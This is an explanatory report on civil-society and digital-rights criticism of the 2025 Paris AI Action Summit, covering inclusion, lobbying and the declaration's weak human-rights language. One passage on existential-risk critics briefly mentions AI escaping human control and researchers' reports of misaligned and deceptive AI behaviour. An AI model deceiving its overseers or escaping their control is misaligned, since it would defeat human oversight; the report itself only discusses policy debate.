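# Digital Rights and Civil Society Criticism of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

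## The summit and the rights groups that criticised it

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France convened it and India co-chaired it. It was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. Heads of government, company executives, researchers and campaigners attended. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration, a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Many human-rights and digital-rights groups were dissatisfied with the summit, and some had predicted they would be.

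Preparation began in the summer of 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five tracks, which covered how to govern AI globally, how to make it trustworthy, what it would do to jobs, how it could serve the public, and its place in innovation and culture. More than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations joined the contact groups that worked on them. The two-day summit closed a week of events. Invited officials, executives, campaigners, researchers, artists and journalists attended a forum on the first day. The leaders met on the second, while founders and investors held a "Business Day" at the start-up campus Station F.

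Britain had capped the earlier summit at Bletchley Park at 100 people from 30 countries and limited it to safety, including the danger that humans might lose control of advanced systems. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli interprets "action" in the new title as adoption. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, offered €50 billion of public money on top of €150 billion that companies had pledged. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and that OpenAI executives said leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data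 centres built than about safety.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the mood that way. But Mark Scott, who had no such interest, similarly wrote in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that attention had moved "almost exclusively, to competition". Safety was still discussed at the side events. The summit's admirers and critics therefore agree that the emphasis changed, but disagree about whether the change was a mistake.

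### Forecasts and verdicts

The groups criticised the summit at different times, and anything they wrote beforehand was a prediction, even if it sounded confident.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published its criticism while the leaders were still travelling. It called the summit "captured by industry interests", citing the agenda and the list of speakers, and objected that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. EFF may well have been right about the main programme, since the Foreign Ministry had listed its event on AI's environmental impact among the side events. However, the summit did include a Forum on AI and Sustainability on 11 February, where one of the summit's critics, Myers West (2025), gave the plenary keynote.

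On 10 February, the day the summit opened, Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty International's technology programme, called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" (Amnesty International, 2025). She asked governments to write rules without exemptions for police, border or security agencies, and to guarantee people an explanation and a remedy when AI-supported decisions affect them. Amnesty told journalists that she would be at the summit on both days. Its senior director of research and policy later wrote in The Wire that the summit had been "a major lost opportunity" and that Macron's opening speech never acknowledged harm to human rights.

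Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of the AI industry's power, were delegates to the summit and published their view of it that week. They thought the summit had set out to interrupt the boosterism around AI, but that the "false urgency" of a global race was about to overwhelm that aim.

The judgements proper came after the close:

- Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, published its own in the week of the summit. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* speaks of "a missed opportunity" and of a failure to centre the people whom AI systems harm.
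- La Quadrature du Net, a French group that campaigns against surveillance, followed on 14 February. La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit* (2025) treats the event as a moment of acceleration on three fronts: AI in public services, investment, and deregulation.
- EDRi (2025), the network of European digital-rights groups, wrote on 19 February that EU leaders had bent to the United States, the industry and some member states.
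- AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, gave its view on 20 February. Its directors, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, wrote that governments had let slip the chance to answer the "bigger-is-better" thinking of the large technology companies.
- ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, also wrote after the event. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) found "lip service to human rights" and a worrying turn towards deregulation.

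These verdicts closely resemble the forecasts, probably both because the forecasts were good and because the groups had made up their minds early. But Access Now and AlgorithmWatch also praised some of the summit's announcements, which would have been less likely if they had settled on their verdicts in advance.

### The statement in *Le Monde*

The broadest protest was a joint statement signed by about a hundred organisations, which *Le Monde* published on 5 February, five days before the summit opened. Mental Health Europe's *Call from a hundred NGOs* (2025) lists four French initiators: Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement, VoxPublic, Amnesty International France and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the French human-rights league. European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) contains the full text and also lists as signatories Access Now, AlgorithmWatch,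 EDRi, La Quadrature du Net, a lawyers' union, a family-planning association and groups from Zambia, Taiwan and Iraq. EFF, ARTICLE 19 and AI Now are not on the list.

The signatories cite harm that is already happening. Public bodies in France, Denmark and the Netherlands have profiled welfare claimants. An Austrian employment service used an algorithm that did not direct women towards IT jobs. In the United States, they write, a tool for predicting reoffending marked Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. They also cite the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI for less than two dollars an hour, and the mining and data centres that damage water and soil in the Global South.

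The signatories say biased data is only part of the problem, because authorities install these systems in societies that are already unequal, often to cut spending. Even a perfectly unbiased tool for predicting reoffending would, in their view, draw attention away from reforming prisons, so better engineering cannot be the whole remedy. They ask for "binding frameworks" and for people to have the power to shape the technology or reject it. They say the EU's 2024 AI Act falls short of this.

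The signatories also call potential existential risks "a distraction" because AI already hurts the most vulnerable, a claim that caused trouble with other critics of AI. The argument is incomplete, because the existence of one harm does not show that another is unreal, or that governments cannot attend to both. The signatories also look beyond present harms themselves, since one of their environmental claims is a projection that by 2027 generative AI will need as much electricity as Argentina or the Netherlands consumes. The claim about distraction makes more sense as a complaint about political attention, and in that form it deserves consideration.

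A second joint statement from the same weeks, the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, also had the backing of more than 100 organisations. It deals only with AI's environmental limits.

### Reform or refusal

Those who signed the same page in *Le Monde* did not all want the same thing. Access Now thanked the French government for convening the summit and thought the declaration had "the right intentions" but no tangible action behind them. It also welcomed Current AI, a funding body that the summit launched to support public interest AI, meaning AI built and governed for general benefit and not mainly for profit. Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI too, and were glad that AI's environmental impact had become an issue in international politics. They refused to join the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI, which they called window-dressing because it imposed no binding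 commitments. Kak and Myers West supported the French effort on public interest AI, but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted the few companies that control the infrastructure.

Some civil society participants were even more positive. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance credited the organisers with including the "Majority World" in the discussions, and wanted future declarations to address its specific problems. But his colleague Nicolás Grossman thought the summit had missed its chance to act on global inequality.

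La Quadrature du Net initiated the Hiatus coalition shortly before the summit. Its members, according to heise online's *France*, include the trade-union federation Solidaires, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and Attac, which campaigns against financial globalisation. In its founding manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, the coalition argues that today's AI systems depend on an enormous accumulation of data, capital and resources in the hands of multinationals and the military-industrial complex, and that improving them takes more chips, data centres, minerals, water and power. Hiatus therefore attributes the damage to the industrial model rather than to individual faulty applications. It says AI intensifies the exploitation of workers in the Global South, strips skilled people of control over their tools, and helps public administrations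 carry out austerity.

Governments justify their support for AI by the race with the United States and China. The Hiatus coalition replies that this policy is "absurd", because Europe has probably already lost the race, and dangerous, because the technology speeds up ecological disaster and concentrates power. Anyone who thinks Europe can still compete will reject the first argument, and the manifesto offers little to change their mind. The second is stronger because it does not depend on who is winning, and Hiatus itself gives it more weight. The coalition ends by demanding democratic control of AI and "a drastic limitation of its uses".

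This falls short of a ban, since the manifesto leaves open that certain applications might serve the general interest. But it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to use AI. Reformers ask what rules should govern a government's use of AI in its welfare offices, while Hiatus asks why it should be used there at all. Groups could still support both approaches. EDRi sent people to the summit to argue for better regulation, and the following week it recommended the manifesto to its readers, calling it "stirring".

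### The other disappointed party

Existential-risk advocates, who worry mainly that very capable AI could escape human control or kill huge numbers of people, were at least as angry about Paris, but for a different reason. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would be severe if not reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the declaration the week before the summit and reported that it contained no thresholds and no plan to set any. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

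Those critics were also reacting to a draft, but the final text did not win them over. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safeguards, deplored the "conspicuous erasure of safety risks" from it. The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* called for protests in several countries from 7 to 11 February, and the group's petition asked for at least one session on treaties to limit catastrophic risks.

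They answer the charge of "distraction" mostly by pointing to evidence. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Transformer replied that researchers were finding increasing signs of misalignment (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and deceptive behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, said after the summit that the science pointed to major risks soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously. Miotti pointed out that the heads of the leading companies themselves admit the danger.

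This answers the claim that the risk is imaginary, but it is a weaker answer to the political complaint that Amnesty's director made in The Wire. The director said that industry had promoted doomsday stories at the earlier summits and that these stories helped to deflect regulation. On this view, the companies' warnings, which Miotti cites as an admission, are part of the problem.

The Paris summit offers a rough test of whether existential risk crowds out subjects such as welfare profiling and predictive policing. Existential risk had almost no place in the official proceedings, but by the rights groups' own account those subjects did not gain room, and investment took the space instead. Transformer noticed the same thing in the draft, which offered little more than "observatories" for AI's effects on energy and jobs. This does not settle what happened at Bletchley Park, where Kak had already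 complained of "complete industry capture", in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished. But she found industry setting the terms at both summits, although the subject had changed from catastrophe to opportunity, which suggests that the topic was not the real problem.

A commentator in Tech Policy Press was pleased that the summit ignored the "far-fetched" risks on the old agenda. Those risks returned to the agenda in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* reports (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, a criticism close to what nearly everyone had said about the Paris declaration.

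The two sets of critics overlapped more than the quarrel over "distraction" suggests. Access Now, Bengio, Encode and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all spoke of a missed opportunity, but they meant different ones. A threshold for dangerous capabilities, for example, would not help a welfare claimant whom an algorithm has flagged. ARTICLE 19 asked for "AI safety, grounded in human rights". TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group whose director attended, included among its regrets in *AI Action Summit* that safety "took a backseat".

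They also signed the same open letter, which asked for a permanent place for civil society in AI governance. Its signatories included Maxime Fournes, co-founder of PauseIA, the French counterpart of PauseAI, as well as Müller and Spielkamp. At least six people who signed the *Le Monde* statement also signed the letter, among them Vanja Skoric of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025) reproduces the letter, which came out on 5 February, the same day as the *Le Monde* statement.

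## Who was invited, who was heard and how companies shaped the summit

The letter asking for a permanent place for civil society came from people who felt shut out of AI governance, and many of the summit's critics felt the same about Paris. A group could be excluded from the consultation beforehand, the Grand Palais itself, the main stage, or the drafting of the declaration. The charge of exclusion is weakest on consultation and strongest on drafting, although drafting is also where there is the least evidence.

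### Consultation before the summit

Five bodies ran France's official consultation: the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute in Paris, the French Digital Council (an advisory body), the think tank The Future Society, and Make.org, a platform for online public debates. They asked the public one question, which is also the title of Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). By the time the consultation closed on 4 November 2024, 11,661 participants had submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes.

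The answers, which Make.org published online, were cautious. Monitoring the expansion of AI and better defining its role in society won 86% approval, and stronger legal frameworks won 81%. Voters also favored limiting AI to specific uses and sectors, a position close to that of the Hiatus coalition. They split 43% to 43% on a proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI. One proposal to ban AI outright drew more support (44%) than opposition (38%).

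These voters were not a representative sample, even of France. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population in the French statistics that Make.org used for comparison. The results are therefore poor evidence of what "citizens" want, though they indicate fairly well what the organisers had heard by November.

The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, trade unions and scientific organisations on five continents. Their demands were more specific:

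- international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and new ways for civil society and the Global South to take part in governance;
- a report card on whether companies keep their commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight;
- a global programme of AI education, and an international task force on disruption to jobs;
- a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards;
- AI for healthcare, climate action and fighting disinformation, where its value is clear, instead of deployment everywhere.

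Civil society also had a place in the contact groups that prepared the summit. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the group on trust in AI included some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. More than 500 organisations attended five meetings that the organisers held for civil society, and about 100 preparatory events took place around the world. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness". She was describing her own work, but neither the Bletchley Park summit nor any critic's account provides an obvious counterexample.

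Even the participation letter, which Renaissance Numérique helped to lead, praised the public consultation. But its signatories objected that governments usually hear civil society only after taking decisions, "in a performative and tick-the-box manner". They asked authorities to open up and publish their process for selecting civil society members for expert groups, and to look beyond the most established organisations. They also called for a duty on authorities to report how they used contributions, and for dedicated funds, because many groups cannot afford to take part.

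The headline above the letter mentions more than 40 civil society organisations, but the list consists of 43 individuals, about a third of them academics. Only two of the organisations named, Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and Data Privacy Brasil, are clearly based in the Global Majority. Although the letter was about inclusion, its reach beyond Europe and North America was evidently somewhat limited, as the summit's was.

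The second request, a duty to respond, seems the most important. The consultation's organisers promised only to analyse the results and submit them to the summit's working groups, so the fate of the experts' demands has to be judged from the summit's outcomes. The summit did better on demands for money and measurement than on demands that would have bound companies. The experts wanted public interest AI, and the summit launched Current AI. They also wanted a task force on jobs, and the organisers worked on a network of observatories to measure AI's effects on work. But the experts' call for mandatory efficiency standards led only to the voluntary Coalition for Sustainable AI, which Access Now criticised for lacking any financial commitment. The experts also wanted clear thresholds for oversight, but Transformer reported that experts who read the leaked draft of the declaration saw no action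 on AI risk in it.

The letter's wider aim was a "full and permanent seat at the table", but the summit series itself has no permanent structure. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes a series that still relies on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, even after a further summit in Delhi. Each host can therefore decide how much room to give civil society.

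### Getting into the Grand Palais

About 1,500 guests were due at the Grand Palais on the first day, according to The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit*. The organisers said in the press kit that they invited people from business and civil society partly for their "commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". That criterion could easily favour supporters over critics.

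Some critics attended the summit, including Access Now, TEDIC and, as delegates, AI Now's directors. Access Now wrote that the organisers had invited only a few civil society organisations, and especially few from the Global Majority; the partners it met there were mostly from the EU. TEDIC also found few civil society representatives, especially from Latin America. It quotes Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, which said that most representatives came from Europe and North America. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), wrote that it was extremely difficult for any civil society organisation to get a ticket.

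Amnesty International said the organisers had failed to support human-rights advocates and community representatives who needed visas to enter France, and had not prioritised funding their participation. If so, the burden would have fallen almost entirely on people from outside Europe, since EU citizens need no visa. Amnesty did not say how many people had asked for help or how many stayed at home.

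These accounts agree, and some come from people who were there, so the imbalance was probably real, but its size is unknown. The organisers published the membership of the contact groups but do not seem to have published a list of guests by country and sector, which would settle the matter.

### The main stage and the side events

Besides the missing panels on discrimination and sustainability, EFF complained that industry speakers "notably outnumber civil society leaders".

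The claim about speakers is plausible, but the surviving evidence is poor. Ludditus' hostile personal blog post *The biggest European IA conference nobody cares about* reproduces a "quick sampler" of 24 names from the programme. Eleven come from companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Airbus and Alibaba. Three lead civil society organisations: Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation, Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons. The rest come from governments, public authorities and international organisations. The ratio of eleven to three is consistent with EFF's claim but proves little about the full programme, because the blogger had listed the most famous guests separately and does not explain the choice of these 24. The list does show that at least one prominent digital-rights campaigner from the Global Majority, Dad, was on the programme.

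The organisers had announced that the first day would focus "largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence", which fits EFF's description of a one-sided agenda. Some of the critics' subjects were on the programme. Project Syndicate, which broadcast from inside the summit, scheduled a discussion of whether AI would be accessible to everyone or only to "a few first-movers or dominant firms". The first listed panellist was Reid Hoffman, an investor and LinkedIn co-founder. EFF acknowledged that a few sessions included human-rights concerns. TEDIC's director found that the human-rights panels were few, low-profile and dominated by large technology companies.

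The sustainability forum at which Myers West spoke ran from 9:00 to 17:30 at the environment ministry, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *Forum pour l'IA durable*. The infrastructure panel that followed her included Nvidia, Google, a data-centre operator, the International Energy Agency, a computer scientist, a Greek investment fund and the German government, but no environmental campaign group. Non-profits such as Data for Good and Climate Change AI appeared later in the day. The summit therefore did address sustainability, though EFF's claim could suggest otherwise. The more accurate complaint is that experts discussed the subject at the ministry while the leaders met at the Grand Palais.

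This separation lasted all week. The French Foreign Ministry counted more than 100 events alongside the summit. Civil society groups ran some of them, such as the session on public AI infrastructure that Chatham House, the Internet Archive and others organised, described in Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress*. The summit's organisers can fairly cite these events as evidence of openness, but CSIS observed that while industry and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". A side event gives a group an audience, but usually one that already agrees with it and doesn't include the ministers it wants to persuade.

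### Who wrote the declaration

Komaitis called the declaration the product of "government-only input". He added that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. TEDIC says countries negotiated the text and reports criticism that they did not consult civil society or academics on it.

The organisers gave a different impression. They wrote in the press kit that the contact groups were responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes", and that the leaders' session on the second day would include guests from business and civil society. Both accounts could be true. The summit produced many outcomes besides the declaration, including Current AI and the observatories, and a contact group could have shaped those without seeing a draft of the declaration. Diplomats could also have finished negotiating the text before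 guests joined the leaders' session.

The French government does not appear to have published drafts, submissions or a list of those who proposed changes. Campaigners who commented on the wording before the summit relied on the copy that Transformer had leaked. The claim that civil society took no part in the drafting is therefore supported only by critics' statements, though nothing on the public record contradicts it. It is also to be expected, because governments normally negotiate such statements among themselves. But if governments alone wrote the declaration, companies did not officially write it either. To use the closed drafting as evidence of corporate capture, critics would also have to show that companies influenced it privately.

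The negotiation among states was an improvement for governments outside the rich world. France expected almost 100 countries, far more than Britain had invited to Bletchley Park. The organisers complained in the press kit that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and that 119 took part in none. Laura Kupe, who helped run an official side event where Barbados's technology minister gave the keynote, told New America that the summit's leaders had worked to include Global Majority perspectives. She pointed to South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria among the countries that endorsed the declaration. Faisal Lalani wanted Global Majority countries to have proportional representation in the long run.

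Africa was better represented than Latin America. *The Forum's Program*, by the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that was a partner of the summit, lists a closed-door discussion of AI in Africa, a dinner on disinformation there and a meeting of ministers from Smart Africa, a network of 40 countries. The Forum also received 770 submissions from 111 countries and selected 50 projects to show at the Grand Palais, according to its report *The Summit*. TEDIC also noted the African Union's presence, but thought that Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica had minimal influence on the agenda.

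These gains are real, but they do not answer the criticism from Amnesty and Access Now. The organisers responded to a complaint about who was missing partly by counting the states that came. Digital-rights groups often exist because they disagree with their own governments, for instance about facial recognition, and they gain nothing when a minister from that government has a larger role at the summit.

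### The argument about the AI race

Kak and Myers West were less interested in the guest list. They had access, and argued that it mattered little, because governments and industry were settling the important questions in private conversations outside the summit. Their argument has several steps:

1. Politicians and companies describe AI as an arms race, which creates a "false urgency".
2. Urgency narrows the choices. A government that thinks it must move fast asks how to build more AI sooner, and stops asking what the technology is for or whether a particular use is wanted at all.
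3. The narrowed choices favour the few firms that already control the infrastructure and the routes to market. Those firms can capture value all along the supply chain, whoever builds the final product.
4. Power therefore concentrates further, while surveillance, control and the replacement of jobs escape scrutiny.

They saw this pattern in three areas. On labour, the usual remedies were retraining and adaptation, but in their view workers needed a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI. On climate, people talked more about AI as a tool for sustainability than about the strain it puts on the climate. They saw the prominence of military AI as another sign that the thinking behind the AI race had taken over.

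The second step is persuasive. The organisers described their work on jobs in terms of "training and adaptation to the new needs created by AI", which assumes those needs will arrive. The third step is more doubtful, because a government that fears losing a race may fund challengers to the leading firms, as France was doing. The organisers also shared much of the diagnosis. In the press kit, they warned of "excessive concentration" in the AI market and presented public interest AI as a remedy.

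Kak and Myers West would reply that a challenger still has to rent computing power and reach customers through the same few companies, so public money spent on challengers ends up with the incumbents. AI Now is right if the money mostly buys chips and cloud services from the present leaders, but urgency could weaken the large firms if it pays for independent infrastructure. The announcements in Paris were too general to show what the money would buy. Some attendees were more hopeful. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports a consensus that the summit had opened more room for competing visions of AI, alongside worry about a push towards deregulation.

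### What lobbying figures can show

If the important conversations happen in private, records of meetings between officials and lobbyists should help show who was heard. The best figures concern the European Commission, which did not organise the summit. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The group also found that 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on the AI Act that year were with corporate interests.

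The imbalance continued in 2025. A later count by the same group, summarised in The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), covers the 13 commissioners involved in "simplifying" EU law. That year, 84% of their meetings were with business groups and 7.8% were with civil society organisations. Business accounted for 182 of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis's 184 meetings and all 84 of Stéphane Séjourné's. The meetings covered many subjects besides AI, so the count does not show whether access on AI got better or worse after 2023.

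The figures also have gaps. Transparency International EU's *Green Deal imbalance unveiled*, which is about climate policy, points out that the Commission used to publish only the meetings of commissioners, their closest staff and directors-general. Most members of the Parliament did not have to publish theirs until November 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission extended its rule in early 2025 from about 400 officials to around 1,500. The transparency database described in Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025) now includes meetings with managers. A rise in recorded meetings since then may simply reflect better records.

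Even a complete register would show only who met whom, not what they said or whether the official changed their mind. Companies also have reasons to ask for more meetings that have nothing to do with privilege. There are more of them, they have more staff, and the law in question regulates their products. The category "business" also includes small software firms worried about paperwork as well as Google. Proving influence would require tracing a particular request from a meeting into a text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* comes closer to this by connecting lobbying by technology companies to the weakening of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in December 2023. But the French, German and Italian governments had also resisted those duties, and it is hard to separate what the companies persuaded them to do from what they wanted anyway.

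EFF's charge that industry had "captured" the summit has the same weakness. Attracting companies was one of the summit's purposes, whereas capture implies that companies diverted a public event from its purpose. The organisers spent several pages of the press kit on France's attractions for investors before describing the summit itself. These included tax schemes, nuclear electricity and a bill to speed up permits for data centres. Macron also invited "a few leading figures in artificial intelligence" to dine with heads of state at the Élysée on the first evening. The French government openly gave companies privileged access because it wanted their investment.

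## What the Paris declaration said about human rights

The Paris declaration shows what governments were willing to promise in public. Two of its six numbered paragraphs mention human rights. The official English text is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

In paragraph 2, the signatories write that the summit "has laid" an open and inclusive approach that "will enable AI to be human rights based", as well as ethical, safe and trustworthy. The sentence contains no commitment that a government could break.

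The signatories then drop the phrase "human rights based". One of the six priorities they affirm in paragraph 3 is that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, which repeats most of the earlier list. They may have felt that an added reference to "international frameworks" covered human rights, but the three actions that follow are about public interest AI, energy and jobs.

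In paragraph 4, the signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" on a long list of questions, which includes human rights law and the protection of human rights alongside innovation, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. This is less than a promise to obey human rights law, which would itself have been modest because governments already have duties under it. Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, who thought the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

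The declaration uses firmer language elsewhere. The signatories "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which the UN's Global Digital Compact had already outlined. They also "will keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity, the only thing they call a risk in the text. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders was pleased with this commitment, but its *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* complains that no practical steps came with it.

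The omissions matter more to the rights groups than the verbs:

- The signatories rule out no use of AI, however harmful.
- They place no duties on companies, police forces or border agencies.
- They offer no explanation, complaint procedure or compensation to people whom AI systems harm.
- They set no deadlines and appoint nobody to check on progress. The nearest thing is a list of later meetings, including a summit in Kigali, at which to "follow up on our commitments".

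The declaration does not contain the words "privacy", "discrimination" or "surveillance". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement had "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms", and a plain reading of the text supports her.

### The limit to civil uses

A footnote to the title restricts the declaration to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with "the approach of previous Summits". The first summit's declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not state this restriction.

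The footnote is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4, where the signatories mention humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. If the declaration does not cover military AI, that reference applies to very little.

The declaration covers the sale of an AI model to a hospital but not the sale of much the same model to an army. For groups concerned with weapons, this omission came at a bad time. Access Now began its assessment of the summit with Google's decision, a week earlier, to revise the guidelines that had kept its AI out of weapons and surveillance.

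The restriction is not unusual, however. The UN resolution that Access Now considers the better standard also covers only the "non-military domain". The footnote does not mention the police, so on an ordinary reading the declaration covers their use of AI, but this makes little practical difference because the signatories ask nothing of them.

### What changed in the drafts

The declaration's final passages on human rights are the same as those in the draft of 30 January that Transformer leaked and the version of 7 February that EU governments received (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The leaders' closed session on the summit's second day therefore cannot have weakened them.

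One sentence about governance did vary between versions. In the version of 7 February, the signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, as in the leaked draft, they only take note of discussions in other forums. A working group that included ten civil society organisations was responsible for the mapping and met for seven months, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

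Earlier versions of the declaration may have been more ambitious. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that the summit appeared to be scaling back again on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The human-rights wording was already in place by 30 January, so any cuts to it probably came before then.

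EU governments had several chances to influence the text. The European Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and on 4 February submitted a version revised after their comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The note does not identify who asked for which changes, so it does not show whether a government, or a company behind one, had the human-rights language softened.

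### Comparison with earlier agreements

Access Now and ARTICLE 19 both judged the declaration against earlier agreements between governments. Access Now pointed to the UN General Assembly, whose main resolution on AI is *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). ARTICLE 19 pointed to what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. The declaration can also be compared with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024.

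| Agreement | Status | Human rights | Limits on use | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Non-binding; 28 countries and the EU | Their protection "needs to be addressed" | None | None |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Non-binding; adopted without a vote | States "must" respect, protect and promote them | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Encourages redress for people harmed by automated decisions |
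| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Binding once in force | AI must be consistent with them | States must assess the need for bans or moratoriums | States must make legal remedies available |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Non-binding; 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Part of a "global reflection" | None | None |

The Bletchley declaration is better on rights than the summit's reputation among rights groups suggests. Its signatories acknowledged "significant risks" in housing, employment and justice, listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. ARTICLE 19 correctly noticed the change of tone. The Paris text is more exact in one respect, because it refers to human rights law, while the Bletchley declaration mentions only human rights.

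Access Now made a more serious charge, that Paris "failed to meet the current consensus standards" at the General Assembly. It said the Assembly's resolutions "prohibit" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. "Prohibit" is too strong, because the 2024 resolution "calls upon" states to "refrain from or cease" using such systems and those that pose "undue risks" to human rights. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) notes that the resolution is non-binding. The resolution also leaves each state to decide which systems cannot comply with human rights law.

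Even with that correction, the Assembly's sentence describes a category of AI that governments should not use, and the Paris declaration contains nothing similar. The resolution also encourages states to promote notice, explanation and redress for people affected by automated decisions, which is close to what Amnesty's Damini Satija asked for in Paris. France almost certainly knew of this language, since it was one of the countries that put the resolution forward.

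The UN resolutions still stand, and the Paris declaration's signatories acknowledge them in paragraph 3. The fairest version of Access Now's claim is that governments in Paris left out the most useful sentence they had already agreed to.

The Council of Europe's convention goes much further on paper. Besides the duties in the table, states that join must identify, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and ensure that people know when they are interacting with one. Canada and Japan signed it in Paris on 11 February, before a side event the Council of Europe held as part of the summit. The Paris declaration's signatories acknowledged the Council's work on AI but did not urge one another to join the convention.

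However, the treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but none of the 20 other signatories had done so by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Signatories also have some choice about how they deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

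ARTICLE 19 called the language on human rights "weak and generic". It is weaker than the language in the UN resolution, even though the resolution needed the consent of many more governments. It is also generic, because both passages would read just as well with "biotechnology" in place of "AI".

### The case for a modest text

The declaration's defenders can argue that nobody intended it to be law. The Commission told EU governments in November 2024 that any statement would be non-binding. Such texts also need the consent of very different governments. Galissaire, though critical of the result, explained that when so many countries draft together, looking for the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The declaration also attracted wide support compared with the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, where CSIS counts 29 and 11 signatories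 respectively.

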